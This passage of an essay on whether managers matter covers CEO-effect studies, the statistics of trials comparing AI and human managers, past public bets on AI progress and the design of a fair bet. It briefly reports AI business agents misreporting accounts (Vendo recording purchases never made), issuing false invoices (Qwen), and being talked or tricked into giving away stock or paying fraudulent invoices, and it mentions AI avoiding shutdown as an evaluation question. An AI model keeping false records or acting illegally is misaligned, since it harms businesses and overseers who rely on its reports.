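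Random numbers produce this effect because chief executives do not stay long enough for luck to even out. If one person runs a company for five years and another for the next five, one of them will have the higher average even if coin tosses decide the profits. The more averages the analysis calculates from the same number of results, the more luck it attributes to individuals.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated Fitza's test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. The analysis has already calculated an average for each company, so the share we should expect from pure luck is:

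(3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,348 ≈ 11 per cent

They got 11.0 per cent from random numbers. But they argue that Fitza should have used a standard correction for the number of averages. This correction reduces the share to zero in the random data, but the share is still 13 per cent in the real data. A multilevel analysis gives 0.1 per cent for the random data and about 22 per cent for the real data.

Fitza does seem to subtract too much for luck. His random data contained only luck, whereas much of the variation in real profits is tied to the company or the industry, which leaves less for luck to explain. His reply in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) is harder to dismiss: under more realistic assumptions about chance, he argues, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method is used. The random numbers in his original test were independent, but real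 luck can last. If a rival collapses, a company may do well for several years, and an analysis that looks for consistent results will attribute them to whoever was in charge.

Other researchers follow managers who change jobs. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked about 500 top managers who each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies, in a sample of about 600 firms. Accounting for who the managers were explained about 5 percentage points more of the variation in return on assets. Managers in the top quarter raised the return by about 3 percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

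Bertrand and Schoar also reran their analysis as if each manager had joined the new company three years early. Most of the changes in policies such as borrowing and acquisitions disappeared from the results, so they must have begun after the manager arrived. This makes it less likely that the company was changing anyway. But boards choose their managers, and a company with good prospects can attract better candidates, so they do not claim to have measured what the managers caused.

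*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) applies a similar check to every company in Hungary from 1992 to 2022. It compares real changes of chief executive with fake ones that the researchers assigned at random to companies that had kept their leader. Any improvement after a fake change must be luck. After this correction, a chief executive who is better than the last one raises performance by about 3 per cent, and a worse one lowers it by about 2 per cent.

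*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) developed another test of whether leaders matter more than chance would suggest. It found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but clear evidence that coaches matter in football, basketball, baseball and hockey. Coaches may have more influence, but their influence is also easier to detect because their records contain many more results, all under the same rules and against similar opponents. A bet on managers would be easier to settle if they too competed many times under similar conditions.

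### Assigning managers at random

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If a coin flip determines which companies get AI managers, hot summers and excellent sales directors will be about equally common in both groups. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but one can calculate how large the differences are likely to be.

The best-known experiment of this kind tested management practices rather than managers. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, which had 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month examining each plant. For the 11 firms in the treatment group, they then spent four months introducing practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects every day, keeping the factory floor tidy and paying for performance. The other firms got only the examination and a little advice.

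Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, output rose by 9.4 per cent and quality defects fell by about half. The researchers estimated that this added $325,000 a year to each plant's profit, a large effect for firms with average sales of $7.5 million. It is the strongest evidence that better management causes better results. So few firms were enough to detect the effect partly because it was large and partly because the consultants recorded each plant's output, quality and stocks continuously instead of waiting for yearly accounts.

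The effects also lasted longer than a one-year bet would run. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that after nine years the original plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted. They still used considerably more of the practices than the comparison plants did, by 19.7 percentage points according to a post on the World Bank's blog. One of the most common reasons for dropping a practice was that a manager had left.

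*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring managers themselves. The researchers brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex, made 186 of them managers, and randomly assigned each manager four teams in turn. Each team, made up of the manager and two workers, had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Its score was its lowest score on the three kinds of problem, so it could not make up for neglecting one kind by doing well on the others. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the team's score, but had to talk to the workers to find out which kind of problem the team was doing worst on.

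Everyone had already taken similar tests alone. Weidmann and colleagues used those results to predict each team's score, then calculated:

manager's contribution = average of (team's actual score − predicted score)

Across 728 team results, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations after adjusting for skill. Without that adjustment, the effect was 0.28, about the same as that of workers one standard deviation more skilled. Good managers made about half as many mistakes in monitoring progress.

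This shows that managers matter, but four teams are too few to identify the good ones. After the adjustment, luck and other influences moved a team's score by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Averaging over four teams halves that to 0.45, which is still twice the typical difference between managers. Reducing it to the size of that difference would take about 17 teams per manager.

The experiment also shows how much the human baseline depends on who is chosen as manager. In about half of the sessions, the people who most wanted to be managers got the job, and in the rest a lottery decided. The volunteers' teams scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than the teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, though the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.09). Choosing people who did well on a resource-allocation test would have produced considerably better managers than either method. An AI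 could therefore beat volunteers but lose to managers selected by such a test.

Laboratory results may not carry over to a company, so Weidmann and colleagues also studied a South American supermarket chain that moves managers between stores. They estimated that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a store's sales by 25 per cent, or $4.1 million a year. This estimate is less reliable than the laboratory result because the chain did not move managers at random, and because the researchers used the same sales records to identify the better managers and to measure their effect on sales. Some managers who were merely lucky would count as better, which would make the effect look larger than it was. *CEOs and Firm Performance* uses its fake changes to correct for this kind of error.

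*Managers and Productivity in Retail*, a study of two other large retailers, found that managers who move tend to go from less productive stores to more productive ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would then attribute the new store's higher productivity to the manager.

### How many businesses would be enough?

The Make Me a Million-Bench results show how easily a small trial can mislead. By Andon Labs' accounts, GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses lost $18, $30, $81, $254 and $64, an average of $89. Claude Fable 5.2's lost $177, $95, $104, $503 and $134, an average of $203. The gap is about $113, but the standard deviations are $95 and $171, so the standard error of the gap is:

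√(95² ÷ 5 + 171² ÷ 5) ≈ $88

The gap is therefore only 1.3 standard errors, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two. As another check, we can divide the ten losses between the two models, five each, in all 252 possible ways. In 64 of these, the gap is at least as large as the real one, so if the models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time. Most of the gap comes from a single business, the funeral programmes that lost $503. Without that business, the gap is $38.

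Suppose the true gap really is $113. A trial has 80 per cent power if it would detect a true gap of that size four times out of five. The number of businesses each model needs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (95² + 171²) ÷ 113² ≈ 24

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true gap. At the same average losses, 48 businesses would lose about $7,000 in total, so a trial of this size would be cheap.

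Detecting a gap half as large would take 94 businesses per model instead of 24. If people ran 15 businesses and AI ran another 15, and their results varied about as much as these did, the trial would reliably detect only a gap of about $140 or more. The figure of 24 is rough because each standard deviation comes from only five businesses. If the true standard deviations are one and a half times as large, the comparison would take 53 businesses per model.

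Running more businesses at the same time doesn't remove luck that they all share. These fifteen opened on the Monday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest days of the year for American online shops, when advertising is presumably expensive. Opening a thousand businesses that day would measure very precisely how each model performs that week, but the results might be a poor guide to how it would perform in March. The organisers would do better to start a few businesses every month.

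The bet would need fewer companies if it used existing ones instead of new ones, because existing companies have past results that help predict their future results. If last year's profit has a correlation of 0.8 with this year's, adjusting for it removes 64 per cent of the variation, so the bet would need 9 companies per side instead of 24.

Under the same formula, the team experiment would need about 320 teams per side to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between AI and human managers. If everyone took part in four teams and earned the £35 that Weidmann and colleagues paid on average, about 400 people would be enough, at a cost of roughly £14,000. The organisers would also have to stop the AI from solving the problems itself. Managers in the original experiment worked on the problems too, and a frontier model that did so would raise its team's score without managing anyone.

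### What to count

Doing nothing would still win Make Me a Million-Bench in a larger trial, so the ranking would be more certain but no more meaningful. The bettors also need to choose the right outcome to measure.

Profit is the obvious measure because it reflects many decisions in a single figure, but a manager can often raise it by moving costs into the future. Suppose a manager cancels $100,000 of maintenance in November, and the machines break down in February and need $250,000 of repairs. Canceling the maintenance raises the measured profit if the bet settles in December but lowers it if the bet settles a year later. A longer trial reduces this problem, as does an independent valuation of the company at the end, since a buyer would pay less for worn-out machines.

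Managers may also influence the accounts. Bertrand and Schoar worried that some managers in their study reported higher profits only because they were more willing to "cook the books". They repeated the analysis with operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate, and still found differences between managers. An AI manager that keeps the accounts could distort them by mistake, as Vendo did when it recorded purchases it had never made. Someone other than the managers should therefore keep the accounts for both sides.

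Sales have the same weakness as Skyfall's revenue target, because a manager can buy them. Staff turnover is informative but easy to misread. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a German bakery chain removed two time-consuming checklists from a random half of its stores. The researchers measured both sales and how many store managers left, and sales rose. If a manager had achieved the same increase by driving the staff harder, turnover might have revealed it. But low turnover can also mean that a manager never fires anyone, as Luna's patience with an employee who kept arriving late suggests.

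It helps to combine measures that are hard to cheat on at the same time. A shop manager can prevent goods from running out by ordering far too much, which is roughly what Mona did with napkins, or reduce stock by letting shelves go empty. *An Anatomy of Managerial Attention* (Adhvaryu, Howell and colleagues, 2025) studied a Colombian supermarket chain with 220 stores, where the average store sells about 55,000 products. Managers who raised sales also reduced the number of products that ran out by 16.7 per cent while holding less stock, which is hard to do without managing the stock better.

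Customer results can include refunds, complaints, reviews and repeat purchases. Repeat purchases are probably the most reliable measure, because a manager can ask only happy customers for reviews or make refunds difficult to request. But they take time to appear, and they are rare in some businesses, such as funeral homes.

Measuring more outcomes also gives each side more chances to find one it won. Suppose the AI and human managers are equally good, and the bettors check five independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a difference. The chance that at least one will do so is 23 per cent. The bettors should choose one main outcome in advance and use the others to check how the managers achieved it.

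Test scores are a poor substitute for any of these outcomes. Weidmann and colleagues found that managers in the South American chain who were better at allocating resources in a test also had higher sales. But Adhvaryu and colleagues found that the most successful managers in Colombia tended to score low on tests of cognitive and emotional ability.

Legality has to be checked separately because the accounts may not show the cost of misconduct such as Qwen's false invoices until long after a trial ends. An auditor could read a random sample of each manager's messages and contracts during the trial. This would probably catch more of the AI managers' misconduct than the human managers', because a scaffold can record everything an agent does, while a person can make an illegal agreement in an unrecorded conversation. For a fair comparison, the auditor would also have to question the human managers'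 suppliers and staff.

### Rare disasters

Even a good outcome measure can mislead if it rarely includes the worst results. Suppose an AI manager earns $20,000 a year more than a human manager would in 98 companies out of 100, but loses $1 million more in the other two. Its average advantage is:

0.98 × $20,000 − 0.02 × $1,000,000 = −$400

The AI is slightly worse on average. But a trial with 24 AI-run companies has a 62 per cent chance of including no disasters, and the results would then show the AI ahead by $20,000. The standard error would not reveal the problem, because it reflects only the variation among the results in the trial. Comparing medians would be even worse, because the size of the disasters does not affect the median even when they occur.

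If none of the 24 companies has a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 companies without a disaster. Small businesses make such a trial affordable, but they also limit the harm it can detect, because a business with $1,000 of capital can show a loss of only $1,000 even if it has done $1 million of damage to somebody else.

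Three hundred companies run by the same model may also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they share its weaknesses. If a fraudster finds a message that persuades the model to pay a false invoice, that message could work on all 300 companies within a day, whereas human managers rarely all fall for the same fraud at once.

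## What do earlier bets on AI progress teach?

Even a large, well-run trial settles a bet only if both sides agree beforehand what its result will mean. The best-known bets on AI were about whether it would reach a set threshold by a set date, and involved no such trial. Two of the sceptics were clearly losing within a year, long before their deadlines, but the argument behind the bets continued.

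### Passing the test without the ability

In April 2022 a contributor to the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30 per cent. Two AI researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), they listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen in time. The table lists the events with Barnett's later view of them.

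| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Guessing already scores 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| One training run using 10³⁰ FLOP or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in about 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
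| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been told |
| A robot that handles dishes reliably at near-human speed | Still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | A lower bar than he had realised |

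Tomás B., a forum member, bet $500 against $500 from Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that at least two of these would happen by 1 January 2026. Another member, Nathan Helm-Burger, bet $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would happen by 1 January 2030. Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

Barnett's doubts began when a Google model scored over 50 per cent on MATH. He had relied on others who called the problems hard, and had seen only hand-picked examples. When he downloaded the whole set, he found some that the website Wolfram Alpha could solve. The previous best score, 6.9 per cent, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model.

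The two would have lost the earlier bet anyway. OpenAI's o1 passed 90 per cent on MATH in 2024, and a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). But the seven events would have been a poor guide to practical competence. In December 2025, weeks before the deadline, journalists talked the AI running their newsroom's vending machine into giving away all its stock.

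Barnett expected a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. He chose benchmarks because people with different theories of AI progress could accept them as neutral. Over two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI radically transforming human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still decades away. Someone who wants to bet on management should therefore have AI manage something, and should read the whole test before betting.

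The odds were also easy to misread. Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500, so they needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even, and Barnett thought when he made the bet that he would probably lose it. The other side needed to be more than 75 per cent sure of winning to expect a profit. As commenters pointed out, a person could sincerely give short timelines a 30 per cent chance and still refuse the bet.

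### When one condition decides everything

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made his best-known offer in 2022, after Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. According to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, AI would have to do at least three of five things:

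- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) reported within weeks that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, thought Musk would probably win if he accepted. By January 2025 they gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030.

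Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. AI Forecast Ledger counts Musk's prediction as a miss. Marcus would probably have lost the first bet and won the second, but nobody accepted either offer.

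A bet that requires only three of five conditions can tolerate a badly chosen one. The writer Freddie deBoer left no such margin in February 2026, when he offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. The stake was $5,000, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. DeBoer chose economic statistics because he thinks terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", as quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*.

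The statistics are clear enough, but there are 17 conditions and deBoer loses if any one of them fails. One is that combined employment in software development, accounting, law, consulting and writing has not fallen by more than 45 per cent. Another is that the top 1 per cent's share of income is below 35 per cent. A commenter on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, a page on a site where people trade predictions for play money, noted that traders priced the individual conditions at 87 to 92 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would be:

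0.9¹⁷ ≈ 17 per cent

The conditions are not independent, because a severe shock would cause several to fail at once. His chance of winning is therefore higher than if they were independent, and traders on Manifold put it at 60 per cent. Still, he could be right about 16 conditions and lose on the seventeenth, perhaps because of a war or financial crisis unrelated to AI.

Scoring predictions separately avoids this. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes two predictions in each of five areas, including mathematics and logistics. In each area, the forecaster gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing the harder one. If AI does all ten, the forecaster was too cautious, and if it fails only at logistics, readers can see where the mistake was. A contest between AI and human managers could likewise score each company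 separately, without requiring AI to win on profit, staff turnover and customer complaints all at once.

### Arguments about wording

Marcus did find an opponent on 30 December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to a bet. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. They kept four of the tasks offered to Musk, dropped the cooking task and added six more. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

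Brundage therefore needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

Three of the added tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. An AI that could do everything else on the list would complete seven tasks and still need one of these three. The result may therefore depend on whether some judges admire a screenplay, which has little to do with most of what Marcus and Brundage disagree about.

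The two men have already changed the wording. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the requirement to convert "arbitrary" proofs, so they replaced it with a test on 20 papers, all of which AI must convert. That is more precise but also very strict. An AI that succeeded with 97 per cent of papers would pass only about 54 per cent of the time:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The science task has a different problem. AI must make paradigm-shifting discoveries "with little or no human involvement". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 is surely a great discovery, but Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards it, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. OpenAI's single-prompt results come closer to meeting the limit on human involvement, but most are less important. Marcus and Brundage let a panel of judges with broad discretion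 decide what counts. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, though it is hard to see how they could be confident about that.

A bet's wording can be much more precise when an official statistic decides the outcome. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would cause explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real American GDP per person has risen by at least 15 per cent within a year. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

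The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If the first estimate falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate, and revisions after settlement don't change the result. These terms took a couple of days to negotiate on X and should prevent most foreseeable disputes.

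The payout in the MacAskill bet changes abruptly at 15 per cent growth. If growth peaks at 14.9 per cent, the MacAskill side pays $60,000, and if it peaks at 15.1 per cent, that side receives $240,000. A difference of 0.2 percentage points therefore changes the result by $300,000, although it would hardly change anyone's opinion of AI. A payout that varied gradually with the distance from 15 per cent would avoid this jump.

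It also matters who decides the outcome of a bet. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has a bet with Holden Karnofsky on AI and world output that runs until 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan notes that he judges the bet himself, with other adjudicators in reserve. This arrangement requires more trust than most opponents have in each other.

### Money that matters less to the winner

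Caplan's bet with Barnett is simpler. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan believed that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, but Barnett thought AI would soon do better. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms they agreed in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. If it gets at least an A-minus on five of them, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

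Caplan would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years after the bet and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. GPT-4 got an A within three months, scoring 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed (Caplan, *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). To rule out that the model had seen that exam, Caplan gave it one from a new course, and he reported that it got the top score in the class (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

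Bryan Caplan had won 24 bets in a row, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He admitted that relying on base rates had failed him but did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck. Those odds are consistent with AI having roughly a 90 per cent chance of an A on each exam. In February 2025, traders gave him a 7 per cent chance of winning, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bet is now nearly useless as a test of AI, but it can stay open for two more years.

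Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms allow for expected inflation, but Caplan remarked that high inflation kept reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $500 repaid after six years buys what $419 bought at the start. The growth bet avoids this problem by tying all payments to the consumer price index.

An index cannot correct for winning in a world where money matters less. At 4:1, MacAskill breaks even if explosive growth has a 20 per cent chance. But suppose everyone is so much richer after the boom that a dollar is worth only half as much to him. His $4 is then worth $2, and the break-even chance p becomes:

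2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3

Someone could believe there is a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth and still refuse the bet. MacAskill will give any winnings to AI safety charities, where money might matter more in such a world, unless it arrives too late.

The problem is worst for people who expect AI to kill everyone, since they couldn't collect if they were right. Caplan avoided this in a 2017 bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by giving him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to repay it. Readers debated the deal on Econlib (2017).

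Barnett and Besiroglu suggested another way to avoid locking up money for eight years, which was to use a series of two-year contracts. Two years would suit a bet on managers well. AI could beat the average shop manager without making money worthless, so neither side would need much compensation for the risk that its winnings would be worth little.

### Predictions about AI-run companies

The most direct forecasting question about AI managers is on Metaculus, where forecasters predict when the first company above a given market cap will be openly run by an AI CEO. The question covers several market caps, and 17 people had answered it by December 2024. For one of the market caps, the median forecast was October 2054, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2033 to 2087.

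A company could be "openly run" by an AI in name only. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named a virtual robot called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, which sounds more like publicity than a transfer of control. And one company with an AI in charge would not show that AI managers are good on average.

Manifold has a question with a nearer deadline, "By Jan 2027, will AI independently run 3 successful companies", with the condition that they "would've previously needed programmers". Traders put the chance at 17 per cent in May 2026, according to the list of related questions beside Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself*. The title doesn't specify how much help an independent AI may have or what counts as success. By a generous reading, the office vending machine that Andon Labs praised might be a successful business, but it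 did little to replace a programmer.

Other questions concern the number of staff. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) gave a 6 per cent chance of this happening before 2030. Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* stood at 37 per cent in April 2025. Both could resolve "yes" even if a brilliant human founder made every decision, and a valuation can reflect investors' hopes before a company has earned anything.

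A 2022 forum essay made a much firmer prediction, ruling out "entirely AI-run companies" by 2043. Its author argued that neural networks can imitate the products of a rule-based system, such as computer code or English, given many examples, but that planning and creativity use symbols in ways that examples do not capture. The author concluded that neither deep learning alone nor deep learning with symbolic rules added would produce general intelligence.

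One of the essay's examples is out of date. In it, a model trained on old Python code could not know that a newer kind of statement was valid, while a programmer could look it up. An agent with a browser can now look it up too. The author originally put the probability in the title at zero and changed it after readers objected. Someone who really believed the probability was zero should accept a bet at any odds, but the essay did not offer one.

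About thirty years ago, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to judge whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. Traders would predict the share price if the board dismissed the chief executive and if it did not, and the difference would be their estimate of the dismissal's effect. In *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, FutureSearch tried the idea with AI forecasts of earnings per share three years ahead. The differences were consistently small compared with the uncertainty. That fits the studies of chief executives, which find that luck has a larger effect than most leaders do. The same method could be used to estimate the effect of replacing a chief executive with an AI, but that effect would be just as hard to distinguish from noise without many companies.

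### Panels and adversarial collaboration

A bet shows only that each side found the odds acceptable, while a panel of forecasters gives probabilities from many people, including those who couldn't find an opponent or don't want to gamble. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

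These dates depend on the last occupation in which AI surpasses people, so they do not show when AI will manage well. If AI surpassed managers in 2030 but psychotherapists only in 2050, the date would be 2050. DeBoer's bet similarly depends on its weakest condition. Definitions may also explain why other forecasts are so much earlier. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a February 2026 Metaculus forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033.

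Panels can badly underestimate AI too. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Unlike Barnett, these forecasters did not lose money for underestimating AI. But panels record everyone's probabilities, so a later reader can work out who was less wrong.

Adversarial collaboration examines the reasons for a disagreement more closely than a bet does. Opponents design a study together and agree in advance which results would change their minds. In the classic example, from management research, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. In the 1980s they designed joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and found that much of the difference came from how they had assigned goals. Erez had given people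 a goal curtly, while Latham had explained the reason for it. A bet on the original question would have paid one of them without revealing why their results differed.

The method has also had a disappointing result on AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. The best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

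Opponents who disagree about managers have an easier task, because they could get an answer from a trial within a year or two. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI can match ordinary shop managers. Before the trial, both sides agree that a narrow win for AI across 100 shops would be four times as likely if AI can match them as if it can't. If AI then wins narrowly, the sceptic's odds move from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent, so the sceptic could pay the bet without claiming to be convinced.

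## What would a fair bet on AI's expected performance as a manager look like?

A year-long trial in the branches of one large organisation could settle much of the disagreement, if both sides agreed on the terms first. The bet below is hypothetical. Its payout depends on how much better or worse the AI managers do on average, so little money changes hands if the result is close.

### The trial and the payout

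Ben is optimistic about AI managers and Ana is sceptical. They find a retail chain with 120 comparable branches. The chain pairs branches that made similar profits last year, then flips a coin to decide which branch in each pair an AI will manage for the next year. A person manages the other, so each group has 60 branches.

Every branch gets a new manager, because the existing managers already know their customers and suppliers. The chain picks 60 of the existing managers by lottery, moves each to an unfamiliar branch, and gives the other 60 work at head office. All the new managers, human or AI, receive the same files and handover.

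The human and AI managers also have the same authority over prices, rotas, stock and hiring, and the same budget, which has to include the manager's own cost. Suppose a person costs $70,000 a year and an AI costs $26,000 ($20,000 in model fees and $6,000 towards a person who handles its legal duties). The AI can spend the $44,000 difference on an extra assistant. It may need one, because human managers also unload deliveries and work the till.

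A branch's score is its yearly profit after all these costs, adjusted for any change in the value of its stock and equipment. An outside accountant does the valuation, so a manager gains nothing by skipping repairs. The result of the trial is:

D = (average AI score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation

Ana and Ben use the standard deviation of branch profits in the year before the trial, say $100,000. They fix it in advance because a disaster during the trial would inflate it. Suppose the two groups do equally well except that one AI-run branch loses an extra $3 million. The AI average falls by $50,000, so D is −0.5. If they used the standard deviation from the trial, that branch would raise it to about $290,000 and D would be only −0.17.

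Ben expects D to be +0.1 and Ana expects −0.5. They set the strike halfway between, at −0.2, and each deposits a stake of $10,000 with a third party. The payout is:

payment to Ben = $10,000 × (D + 0.2) ÷ 0.5

A negative result means that Ben pays Ana, and neither can lose more than the stake.

| D | AI's average, per branch | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 or more | At least $30,000 better | Ana pays $10,000 |
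| +0.1 | $10,000 better | Ana pays $6,000 |
| −0.05 | $5,000 worse | Ana pays $3,000 |
| −0.2 | $20,000 worse | Nobody pays |
| −0.5 | $50,000 worse | Ben pays $6,000 |
| −0.7 or less | At least $70,000 worse | Ben pays $10,000 |

With 60 branches in each group, luck gives D a standard error of about 0.18. Good luck beyond the cap earns the winner nothing extra, so each side expects to win about $5,750 rather than $6,000. Each side also estimates that it has about a 5 per cent chance of losing through bad luck alone.

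Those figures assume that Ana and Ben are certain of the true gap. If each thinks their own estimate could easily be wrong by 0.3, their expected winnings fall to about $4,800 and their chance of losing rises to about 20 per cent, but both still want the bet.

### Why not just ask who wins?

A yes-or-no bet on whether D is above zero would be simpler, but at even odds it would heavily favour Ana. Ben estimates his chance of winning at 71 per cent, while Ana estimates it at 0.3 per cent. On a $10,000 stake, he would expect to win about $4,200 and she would expect to win nearly $10,000.

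They could correct this by betting at even odds on whether D is above −0.2. Each would then expect to win about $9,000, more than under the sliding payout. But a change in D from −0.21 to −0.19, which is too small to justify changing anyone's mind about AI, would move $20,000 from one of them to the other. Under the sliding payout, the same change would move $400.

The type of bet also affects which strike is fair. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain that a contract whose payment rises steadily with the outcome reveals the average that traders expect, whereas an even-money bet on a cutoff reveals their median. Suppose someone sees a 90 per cent chance that D will be 0 and a 10 per cent chance that a flaw common to all the AI managers will push it to −1. The median is 0 but the average is −0.1, so the fair cutoff for an even-money bet would not reflect the possible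 disaster. The cap on payments also reduces the disaster's effect on the strike, so this person's fair strike with the cap is about −0.06.

### Finding the strike honestly

Setting the strike at the midpoint of two stated forecasts rewards lying. If Ben pretends to expect −0.1, the strike falls to −0.3. By his real estimate, he then expects to win $8,000 instead of $6,000, before allowing for luck.

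They can remove this temptation by having each pay the other in proportion to the square of their own error:

payment to Ben = K × [(D − Ana's forecast)² − (D − Ben's forecast)²]

If K is $16,667 and both are honest, this simplifies to $20,000 × (D + 0.2), which is the payout above. If Ben claims to expect −0.1, he still gets the lower strike, but the bet shrinks to $13,333 × (D + 0.3) because the two forecasts are closer together. He expects $5,333 from this, which is $667 less than if he had been honest.

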